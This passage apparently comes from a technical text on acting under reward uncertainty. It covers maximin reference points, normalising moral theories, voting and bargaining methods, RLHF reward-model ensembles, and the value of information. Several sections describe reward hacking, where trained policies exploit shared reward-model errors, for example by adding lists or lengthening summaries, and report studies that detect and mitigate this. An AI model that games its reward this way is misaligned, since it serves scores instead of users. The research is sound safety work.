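Applying the same multiplier and the same constant to every hypothesis changes none of these choices. The agent needs a shared unit for all three rules and a shared zero for maximin. If the agent can decide when to stop, adding a constant to the reward for each step, instead of to the total, favours longer or shorter policies.

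### Choosing a zero point in Lavaland

The zero point mattered to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues because their lava-avoiding robot planned with maximin. They prove that shifting all the terrain features on the training map by a constant doesn't change the robot's posterior. The shift doesn't change a plan that maximises expected reward either, but it can change a maximin plan.

When two actions have feature lists $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, subtracting $\phi_2$ from both lists gives the second action a zero for every feature, so it earns 0 under every set of weights. The first earns $w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$, which is negative whenever the weights $w$ favour the second action. If even one set of weights in the posterior does so, the first action's worst score is below 0 and the robot picks the second. Subtracting $\phi_1$ instead would bias the robot toward the first action.

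In the report example, maximin picks whichever of the three options is set to 0 under both hypotheses. For instance, if the agent shifts each hypothesis so that the short summary scores 0, the long report scores −20 and 20, the combined report scores −4 and 16, and maximin picks the short summary. The agent treats the option at 0 as a default and leaves it only for one that is better under every hypothesis.

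Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. One gives the robot's initial state a value of zero under all weights, so that it tends to stay put when its reward estimates vary widely. Another assigns zero to the average features of the paths that the written reward function produced in training, which makes behaviour like that in training the default. The last subtracts the log normaliser,

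$$c_i = \log \int_\xi \exp\big(w_i^\top \phi(\xi)\big)\, d\xi,$$

from the reward of each path $\xi$. The difference is the log probability that a noisy planner with weights $w_i$ would take that path, so the robot favours paths that compare well with the alternatives under every set of weights. Because the log normaliser behaves like a smoothed maximum, this version is a relative of minimax regret, which subtracts the value of the best policy.

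They compared these options before running the main experiment. The choice of reference point had a substantial effect, though a smaller one than switching to per-step worst cases. The training average did best, which they explained by noting that the test maps contained a new terrain but usually still had a path similar to those in training. They expected the right choice to depend on the situation. The training average would presumably lose its advantage on maps where lava blocked every familiar route.

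A reference point doesn't set the scale. In inverse reward design, the scale depends on $\beta$, the designer's assumed skill. Doubling all the reward weights changes the likelihood in the same way as doubling $\beta$, so the robot can't tell whether the stakes are higher or the designer was more careful.

### Normalising moral theories

The same problem arises when someone is unsure which moral theory is right. Halving average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population is wrong under average utilitarianism but required under total utilitarianism. To maximise expected value across both, a person has to compare how bad the two mistakes would be, and the theories have no obvious common unit. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study ways to create one by rescaling the theories' scores so that some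 statistic is the same for each theory. They judge these methods by a principle of "equal say", under which equally probable theories should have equal influence.

*Range normalisation* gives every theory the same gap between its best and worst options. In one objection to this method, Sophie gives 99% probability to a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% to an absolutist theory that forbids lying. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad for the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are for the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie. This would be true even if she gave the absolutist theory a probability of 0.000001%.

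*Variance normalisation* equalises the spread of all the scores, which reduces the weight of theories that sort nearly everything into two extreme groups. A geometric argument for it represents a theory's scores for $n$ options as a point in $n$-dimensional space. Theories that rate all options equally, and so have no influence on a decision, lie along a single line. The straight-line distance from that line is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores, so theories at equal distances have equal variance. But other measures of distance support other methods, including range normalisation. MacAskill and colleagues also argue that variance normalisation equalises voting power, meaning how much each theory gains, on the common scale, from a tiny increase in its probability. A researcher who worked with them on the problem is less confident, and describes the search in the post *Intertheoretic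 utility comparison* as having failed "in a certain sense".

Either method would undo the multiplication by 10 in the report example and restore the combined report as the choice. However, normalising within a single decision also removes real differences in stakes. In the three-hypothesis case, the scores under H3 vary by only 4 points, because a user who wanted slides will be disappointed anyway. Range normalisation multiplies that range by 5 to match the others. If H3 had a probability of 0.6 and H1 and H2 had 0.2 each, this would switch the expected-reward choice from the combined report to the short summary.

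MacAskill and colleagues reject normalising within each decision partly for this reason, and partly because it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A. They prefer to normalise across all the decisions a person might face. This requires a probability distribution over possible sets of options, and they admit the method would be much harder to use. They say they are defining the correct choice, not a procedure for finding it, but someone building an agent needs the procedure.

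Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the result. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) describes a grant-maker who is unsure whether animals count morally. Applications for cash transfers, vegan leaflets and disease eradication score 10, 20 and 15 if animals count, and 10, 0 and 9 if they don't. If the two theories are equally likely and their scores are scaled to have equal variance, disease eradication wins. Now add a proposal for cruel and nearly useless experiments on rats, which scores −50 if animals count and 0 if they don't. This greatly increases the variance under the theory that animals count, so rescaling shrinks the differences between the original three options under that theory, and cash transfers win. Calculating the variance only over options that aren't worse than some other option under every theory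 would prevent this particular reversal.

### Voting in reinforcement learning

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, applied these ideas to agents that act over many steps. In their grid worlds, a runaway trolley will hit the people on its track unless the agent diverts it towards one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes. The paper's supplement shows that the agent's choice depends on the scale of the deontological penalty. With five people on the track and equal probabilities for the two theories, an agent that maximises expected reward diverts the trolley if the penalty for doing so is −1, but does nothing if it is −10.

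One of their alternatives is *Nash voting*. Each theory has a voting policy trained on that theory's reward. Every policy gets the same number of votes for an episode, and the agent weights the votes by the theories' probabilities. In a one-off decision, each policy puts all its votes on the action its theory ranks highest, so the more probable theory wins however large $X$ is. With two trolley problems in a row, the result depends somewhat on the stakes, because a policy can save votes for the second problem. Nash voting also tends to miss compromises. When the agent could do nothing, push a large man in front of the trolley or divert it towards two people, it almost never diverted the trolley, although both theories ranked that option second when $X$ was above 2. For the same reason, an agent using Nash voting would be unlikely to write the combined report.

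The result also depends on how the voting system uses probabilities. Suppose the agent scales each theory's voting budget, rather than its votes, by the theory's probability, and a vote of size n uses n² of the budget. Utilitarianism at 60% then outvotes deontology at 40%, but splitting deontology into two versions with the same preferences, at 20% each, reverses the result. An agent that listed one reward hypothesis twice could give it too much weight in the same way.

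*Variance voting* removes the tactics by deriving the votes from each theory's values. Let $Q_i(a)$ be the future reward that theory $i$ expects from action $a$ in the current state under the shared policy, $\bar Q_i$ its average over the available actions, and $p_i$ the theory's probability. The agent takes the action with the largest total vote

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{\sigma_i}\,\big(Q_i(a) - \bar Q_i\big).$$

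To get $\sigma_i$, the agent computes the variance across actions in each state it visits, averages these variances, and takes the square root. A theory that is indifferent between all actions everywhere has no influence on the vote. This agent took the stakes into account and compromised when the two probabilities were close.

Variance voting was vulnerable to irrelevant options. Adding a "doomsday" action that scored −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology often made the agent stop diverting the trolley, although it never chose doomsday. Deleting the action would help, but adding a third theory that had a tiny probability and ranked doomsday highly would bring the problem back. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the problem to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which rules out any deterministic voting system that respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options, unless one voter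 dictates the result. Training may also fail to settle, because the policy and the variances affect each other. Their experiments used two theories, small grids and a single training run per variant, so they demonstrate these flaws but don't show how common they would be in larger systems.

### Bargaining and the return of the zero point

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider a method that needs no common unit. The *Nash bargaining solution* picks the option that maximises

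$$\prod_i \big(u_i(a) - d_i\big)^{p_i},$$

where $u_i(a)$ is the value of option $a$ under theory $i$, $p_i$ is the theory's probability, and $d_i$ is the value at the disagreement point, meaning what happens if the parties fail to agree. Multiplying one theory's values by 10 multiplies the product by the same factor for every option, and adding a constant cancels in the subtraction. In the report example, with each hypothesis's worst score as the disagreement point, the combined report wins whatever the multiplier on H2.

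Moral theories don't actually negotiate, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest using the worst available value for each theory, the result of following a randomly drawn theory, or the result of doing nothing. The choice can change the outcome, much as the reference point did for the lava robot.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other objection is that the result of bargaining depends on how the agent groups its decisions. Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and between giving money to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She finds two moral theories equally probable. One gives most weight to the donation, and the other to not killing. If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should toss a coin both times. If she bargains over both together, she should let the two die and give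 the money to reduce extinction risk, which nearly satisfies both theories. An agent that plans one task at a time would therefore hedge differently from one that plans a whole day. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of maximising expected value is better than bargaining.

### Whether questions can settle the scale

Gambles are the standard way to measure how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. An agent could ask a user who wants a summary to choose between a guaranteed combined report and a lottery between the other two documents. Under H1, the user is indifferent when the lottery gives an 80% chance of the short summary, since 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, the reward for the combined report. Multiplying every reward in H1 by 10 leaves the answer at 80%, so such questions can measure differences within one hypothesis but can't compare H1 with H2.

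A useful question has to compare rewards across the hypotheses. The agent could ask a manager who knows both kinds of reader how likely a reader must be to want a summary before the manager would send the short version instead of the long one. If the manager maximises expected reward and answers with probability $q$, the multiplier on H2 relative to H1 is $q/(1-q)$. An answer of 1/2 means the scales are equal, and 10/11 means H2 needs a multiplier of 10.

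Riedener (2020), in *An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty*, gives a general theorem for theories of value. Suppose each theory and the person's overall ranking under uncertainty satisfy the usual axioms for choosing between gambles, and a further condition links the overall ranking to the theories. Then the ranking has an essentially unique expected-value form, and it determines how the theories compare. Russell (2021), in *The Value of Normative Information*, starts from the premise that it is always worth learning part of the truth about which theory is right. Given some technical assumptions, someone who accepts this must rank options by adding up one utility function per theory. The sum implies some rate for trading gains under one theory against losses under another, but the premise doesn't determine what that rate should be.

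Both results assume a ranking under uncertainty, which a person unsure about morality may not have. A principal is often in a better position. The manager, for example, may know from experience which mistake is worse. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest asking human experts for values directly, or inferring a scale from the actions the experts recommend under uncertainty. This inference depends on the rule behind the recommendations, so applying the formula above to the answers of a manager who used maximin would give the wrong scale.

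The agent could also set the scale using a unit that is worth the same under every hypothesis, such as a minute of the user's time. If avoiding the wrong document is worth a ten-minute wait under H1 and a hundred-minute wait under H2, H2 needs a scale ten times as large. The choice of unit can decide the outcome. MacAskill and colleagues point out that if average and total utilitarianism are scaled to agree about worlds containing one person, total utilitarianism dominates nearly every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism dominates if they are scaled to agree about worlds with $10^{100}$ people. A minute of the user's time is a safer unit because its value is close to what is at stake in choosing a document.

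These questions about gambles don't determine the zero point, because adding a constant to the rewards under one hypothesis doesn't change any preference between gambles. Expected reward and minimax regret don't require a zero point, but a designer who uses maximin still has to set one by choosing what the agent does by default.

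## Hedging across learned reward models when training language models

Developers of language models usually learn a reward function from human judgments instead of writing one by hand. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores answers, to predict the choices. They then train the language model to write answers that score highly. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Many reward models can fit the same comparisons, so a developer can train against one of them, hedge across several, or collect more comparisons.

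### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)\big)}.$$

People are equally likely to prefer either of two answers with equal scores, and if one answer scores two points higher, they prefer it 88% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

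Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the fit. If several reward models each have their own constant, the lowest of their scores means little, because maximin needs a shared zero. The paper therefore adds a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which centres the scores on zero. The comparisons do fix the unit, because a one-point lead always stands for the same odds. But odds measure how consistently people prefer an answer, not necessarily how much worse off they would be with the other one. For example, nearly everyone prefers a text without a typo, even though the typo does them little harm.

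The language model is now the policy $\pi$, and the standard training objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes that movement. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. A simpler method, *best-of-n sampling*, leaves the language model unchanged, draws $n$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

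Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Suppose sixteen answers are equally good and the reward model's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will be too high by about 1.77 on average, and this error grows with the number of answers. Training also moves the policy towards answers unlike those that people compared, where the reward model has less relevant training data. The score keeps rising, but true quality often improves at first and then declines. Researchers call this *overoptimisation*, a form of *reward hacking*.

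### Ensembles as sets of hypotheses

An *ensemble* is a group of reward models trained for the same task, usually on the same data but with different random seeds. Each model is a reward hypothesis that fits the comparisons about equally well. An ensemble of five is a small sample of the hypotheses that fit, and may not include the intended reward. Averaging the models' scores still helps if their errors are independent. In the example with sixteen answers, averaging five models would cut the winning answer's average error from 1.77 to 0.79.

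Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ that $k$ members give an answer:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - R_{\text{mean}})^2.$$

The mean is the expected-reward rule with equal probabilities. The worst-case score is maximin applied to each answer separately, as the lava robot applied it to each step. The last score is the variance penalty with weight $\lambda$.

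### One formula behind the scoring rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat an answer's reward as a random variable with distribution $p(r)$ and replace it in the training objective with a single number, the *effective reward*.

For the pessimistic version, imagine an adversary who can replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ but pays $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

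$$\tilde r = \min_Q \big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

To solve this, define $Z = \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which is $p$ tilted towards low rewards. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q^*) - \beta\log Z.$$

The last term doesn't depend on $Q$, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The adversary therefore chooses $Q^*$, and the effective reward is $-\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$.

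The optimistic version starts from a different question. Shift the rewards so that the highest possible one is 0, and suppose that an answer with reward $r$ is "optimal" with probability $e^{r/\beta}$. Averaging over the uncertain reward gives $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior, then gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. Matching this to the best policy for a known reward gives an effective reward of $+\beta\log \mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$. The two results combine into

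$$\tilde r = \pm\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{\pm r/\beta}\big] = \mu \pm \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \cdots,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward. With the plus sign, uncertainty raises an answer's effective reward, and with the minus sign it lowers it. Neither version maximises expected reward. An agent that averaged the original training objective over its hypotheses would use $\mu$, since the KL term is the same under all of them. The optimistic version averages $e^{r/\beta}$ instead of $r$, and that average grows with the spread.

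With the minus sign, the formula gives the older rules as special cases. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary changes less and the effective reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $Q^*$ puts all its weight on the lowest reward, which gives the worst-case score. If the reward is normally distributed, the series ends after the variance term, leaving the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

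In the original report example, the short summary scores 10 or −10 with equal probability, and the combined report always scores 6. The combined report's effective reward is 6 for every $\beta$ and either sign. The short summary's varies:

| $\beta$ | Pessimistic | Pessimistic, variance term only | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −4.3 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| 5 | −6.6 | −10.0 | 6.6 |
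| 2 | −8.6 | −25.0 | 8.6 |

When $\beta$ is below about 6.1, the blind guess ranks above the combined report under optimism. When $\beta$ is 2, the summary's value under the variance penalty is −25, even though its score can't fall below −10.

Hahami and colleagues present $1/(2\beta)$ as a principled replacement for a hand-tuned $\lambda$. For simplicity, they assume that the adversary's $\beta$ equals the penalty coefficient for moving the policy. If the two differ, the designer has to choose a number again. Small ensembles also estimate variance poorly, with a relative error of about 71% for five members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the later terms of the series are even harder to estimate. The paper contains no experiments, so the evidence on how well the rules work comes from elsewhere.

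### The first ensemble experiments

Coste and colleagues used an earlier set-up by Leo Gao and co-authors, in which a large "gold" reward model replaces the human labellers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled answers to 46,000 prompts. The smaller reward models learned from those labels. Coste and colleagues also ran a version with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate human disagreement. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in the random seed used for the final stage of training.

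With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised scores showed no overoptimisation, but the mean score did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two conservative scores still needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent overoptimisation, while a single reward model needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance.

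Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and also varied the members' *pretraining*, the initial stage in which a language model learns from general text. They pretrained five models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task had almost the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But on two of the three tasks, two models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different answers, out of sixteen, more than half the time.

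In a Reddit summarisation task, the summary that a single reward model scored highest beat the starting model's summary 85.3% of the time on average. The win rate rose to 87.3% when an ensemble of reward models with shared pretraining chose the summary, and to 90% when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons. Using a separate language model to judge policies trained by reinforcement learning revealed more reward hacking.

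Experimental results differ on how much pessimism adds. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores. The mean was usually at or near the top, and the minimum did worse than the others. One possible reason is that they drew at most 64 answers per prompt, which leaves less room to exploit a single faulty member than drawing 12,500 does. In their results, the diversity of the members mattered more than how their scores were combined.

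### Errors that all members share

Even pretraining the ensemble members separately didn't prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because every member rewarded the same changes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers containing lists rose to roughly 50%. In the human comparisons, lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. Summarizers trained for quality wrote summaries that were twice as long and copied more from the source. Those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

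A simple decomposition shows why the scoring rules can't help here. Write member $i$'s score as

$$R_i = r^* + b + e_i,$$

where $r^*$ is the intended reward, $b$ is an error that all members share and $e_i$ is the member's own error. The mean, the minimum and the variance-penalised score all contain $b$ in full. The variance doesn't contain it at all, because $b$ moves every score by the same amount. A policy can therefore increase $b$ without causing any disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but underestimate it far from the training data. Training can push a policy into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

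*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) later measured how much errors overlap among ten language models acting as judges. Their average error correlation ($\rho$) was 0.206 on RewardBench, a test set for reward models. By the usual formula for correlated votes, $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, the ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never bring that number to five. When one judge was wrong about an item, another judge was also wrong half the time.

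*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models from one public leaderboard. In every pair, when both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models, so better ensemble members may be less independent. Some of the overlap in reward models comes from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, and the differences persisted when the researchers controlled for the preference data. An ensemble built on one base model will tend to share that model's bias. Mixing base models should help with this problem, but *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that all members may still respond to the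 same misleading feature. Low disagreement is therefore evidence that the members are consistent with each other, but they could still be wrong.

### Measuring and using the uncertainty

Pessimism also depends on how well a method measures the uncertainty that ensemble members don't share. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared four methods that give each answer a score and an interval around it. The first uses an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, and the second uses an ensemble of lightweight adapters that adjust all the model's layers. The third switches off random parts of one model and records how much the score changes. The fourth uses a Bayesian linear scoring layer, whose uncertainty is largest for answers with features that the training comparisons hardly cover.

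The researchers counted a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two answers didn't overlap, and favoured methods whose correct predictions were confident and whose wrong ones weren't. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the small networks on one of the three training sets. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model. The models ranged from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, though the adapters and the random switching-off were tested only up to 4 billion. All the tests used fixed comparisons, so they don't show whether the intervals stay useful once a policy is optimised against the reward model and can exploit its errors, which is where Eisenstein and colleagues saw ensembles fail.

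Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained policies using estimates of how much reward models disagree. Their method leaves the average score unchanged but multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of the scores, so the policy moves less where the reward models disagree. They trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small 2019 language model, with the method and 80 without it. Ten reward models with 2 billion parameters each supplied the scores, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting model was 5% with the method and 29% without it. The average true reward was 0.34 with the method and 0.31 without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The benefit was reliability, which matters to a developer who trains only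 one model.

The researchers also tested policies with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, using large language models as judges that each gave an interval of plausible scores. Training used random scores from the interval, and evaluation treated the midpoint as the true reward. In one case the share of worse policies fell from 36% to 7%, and in another only from 48% to 41%. This design assumes the judge is right on average, so it can't detect an error shared by training and evaluation.

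Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\,(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)}.$$

Here $\sigma_m$ measures disagreement among value estimates, $\sigma_h$ measures disagreement among human raters, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two. On a ten-by-ten grid with three traps that gave a misleading reward, visits to the traps in the last 100 episodes fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. On a smaller grid, measuring uncertainty without acting on it reduced average trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, whereas the full method reduced them to about zero. The agent's true return there was still negative, at −4.0, compared with −19.8 for ordinary learning.

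The evidence comes from grid worlds and simulated walking robots, not language models. The three raters were also simulated, and Singha programmed one of them to give erratic scores at the traps, so disagreement marked the places to avoid. The formula also makes bad actions look better when they are uncertain, because dividing a negative value by a number above 1 moves it closer to zero. With a divisor of 2, for example, −10 becomes −5.

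Another approach, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is to subtract a learned penalty during best-of-n sampling that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. This could catch an error that all the models in an ensemble share, if exploiting the error takes an unusual answer. It would also penalise excellent but unusual answers.

### Conservative training followed by more reward hacking

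A developer can also be conservative by keeping the policy close to its starting model in a first stage of training, before optimising it against a reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that this made later reward hacking worse. They trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, by *direct preference optimisation*, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The versions differed in how strongly the policy was held near its starting point. Each version then continued training online on school mathematics problems, with three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models scoring its new answers.

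The damage measure adds up the periods in which the reward models' rescaled score exceeded the share of correct answers. It was 31.1 for the weakest constraint, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the strongest. The suggested explanation is that a tightly constrained policy writes less varied answers, on which the reward models disagree more, and online training exploits this disagreement.

The result is interesting but rests on thin evidence. Three values fall into a predicted order by chance one time in six. The damage measure ignores negative values of the rescaled gap between the scores, and the gap was negative for most of the training. The strength of the online penalty also depended on the first-stage setting, so the difference is hard to attribute to the first stage alone. The proposed mechanism also has problems. Entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's outputs are, was nearly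 the same in all three versions before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with the strength of the constraint, but the explanation requires it to fall.

The online stage maximised the mean of the three reward models without penalising their disagreement. The experiment therefore gives a reason to doubt that early caution protects a policy later, but it doesn't test the worst-case or variance-penalised scores.

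### Spending on pessimism or on more labels

Pessimism can require fairly little extra compute. An ensemble of five separate reward models needs five rounds of fine-tuning and five scores for every answer, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model with three scoring layers gave similar results to three separate models. Scoring layers on the same model share nearly all of its learned parameters, so they are likely to share errors too.

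Coste and colleagues varied the number of labels as well as the scoring rule. More labels improved the results with or without an ensemble, and ensembles improved them further at each amount of data. However, the labels came from the gold model rather than from people, and the experiment doesn't show how many human labels an ensemble could replace.

The choice of answers to label also matters. More comparisons of ordinary answers mainly reduce the errors on which members differ, and an ensemble already reduces those. If every member favours lists, the developer needs people to judge the list-filled answers that the trained policy now writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of reward-model and policy training, again with a gold model in place of people. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round as the reward models came closer to the gold model,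 but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Starting every round from the original policy was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

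## What it is worth to know the intended reward

Collecting more labels costs money, and asking a user a question takes their time and patience. Whether either is worthwhile depends on how much better the agent will act once it has the answer. The *value of information* is the expected gain from deciding after an answer instead of before it, without subtracting the money, time or patience spent on the query. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) point out in *Moral Uncertainty* that this is the most an agent should give up for the answer, which may be far more than it has to give up.

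### Perfect and imperfect answers

Let $p_i$ be the probability of reward hypothesis $r_i$. An agent that doesn't ask does best with the policy $\pi^*$ that has the highest expected reward. This is its best hedge, although it may happen to be optimal for one of the hypotheses. An agent that gets a perfect answer learns which hypothesis is true and follows the best policy for it. The value of perfect information is the difference:

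$$\text{VPI} = \sum_i p_i \max_\pi V_{r_i}(\pi) - \max_\pi \sum_i p_i V_{r_i}(\pi).$$

In the original report example, with H1 and H2 equally likely, the first term is 10 and the second is 6. A perfect answer is therefore worth 4, and the agent should ask when doing so reduces its reward by less than 4.

Most answers are imperfect. The user may misread the question, or may not yet know what they need. An answer $y$ then only changes the probability of each hypothesis from $p_i$ to $P(r_i \mid y)$, and its value is

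$$\text{VOI} = \sum_y P(y) \max_\pi \sum_i P(r_i \mid y)\, V_{r_i}(\pi) - \max_\pi \sum_i p_i V_{r_i}(\pi).$$

Suppose the user's answer is right 90% of the time, whichever document they want. If the user answers "short", H1 has a probability of 0.9, and the short summary's expected score is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

| What the agent writes | Expected score after "short" | Expected score after "long" | Average |
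|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Long report | −8 | 8 | 0 |
| Long report with a one-page summary | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An agent has to choose a row if it doesn't ask, and gets 6 at best. If it asks, it can choose the best entry in each column and gets 8 either way, so the answer is worth 2. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, use a table like this to explain that information can't have a negative value because the average of the column maximums is never lower than the highest row average.

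The general proof follows the same reasoning. After any answer, the agent is still free to follow $\pi^*$, so its best expected score is at least the score of $\pi^*$ at the new probabilities. Before the answer arrives, the new probabilities average out to the old ones, because $\sum_y P(y)P(r_i \mid y) = p_i$. Therefore

$$\sum_y P(y)\max_\pi \sum_i P(r_i \mid y)V_{r_i}(\pi) \;\ge\; \sum_y P(y)\sum_i P(r_i \mid y)V_{r_i}(\pi^*) = \sum_i p_i V_{r_i}(\pi^*),$$

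and the value of information is at least zero. A perfect answer is one case of this. It is also the most valuable case, since under $r_i$ no policy can score higher than the best policy for $r_i$.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove the result from the shape of the curve that shows the best available expected score at each probability of H1. In the report example, the curve is flat at 6 between 0.2 and 0.8, where the combined report is best, and climbs to 10 at both ends. Each possible answer would give the agent a new probability of H1, and the average of these, weighted by how likely each answer is, equals the current probability. Because the curve is convex, asking can't lower the expected score. If the agent starts on the flat stretch, asking raises the expected score only if some answer could move the probability off that stretch.

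The theorem is usually named after I. J. Good, who published it in 1967 to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is equally correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces several earlier versions. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that went unnoticed until Brian Skyrms found it in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Savage gave an independent proof in his 1954 book.

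Information is worth nothing when one policy is optimal after every possible answer. Torsell requires the whole set of optimal acts to be the same after every answer, which is slightly too strict. For example, when the answer is right 80% of the time, the combined report ties for best at 6 with the short summary after "short" and with the long report after "long". The optimal sets differ, but the agent can write the combined report in both cases, so the answer is worth nothing.

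### The link to regret

Perfect information is worth exactly the expected regret of the best hedge. The formula for VPI subtracts the expected score of $\pi^*$ from the average score of the best policy for each hypothesis, and under any one hypothesis that difference is the regret of $\pi^*$:

$$\text{VPI} = \sum_i p_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi^*, r_i) = \min_\pi \sum_i p_i\,\text{Regret}(\pi, r_i).$$

The second equality holds because the best score under each hypothesis doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the policy with the highest expected reward also has the lowest expected regret.

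In the case with three hypotheses, where the full report is 90% likely and the user may want slides, the long report is the best hedge by expected reward. Its regret is 20 under H1, 0 under H2 and 4 under H3, so a perfect answer is worth 0.05 × 20 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2. If the agent learned to make slides that score 20 under H3, the long report's regret there would be 35 and a perfect answer would be worth 2.75. The agent's uncertainty would be the same, but learning that the user wants slides would be more useful.

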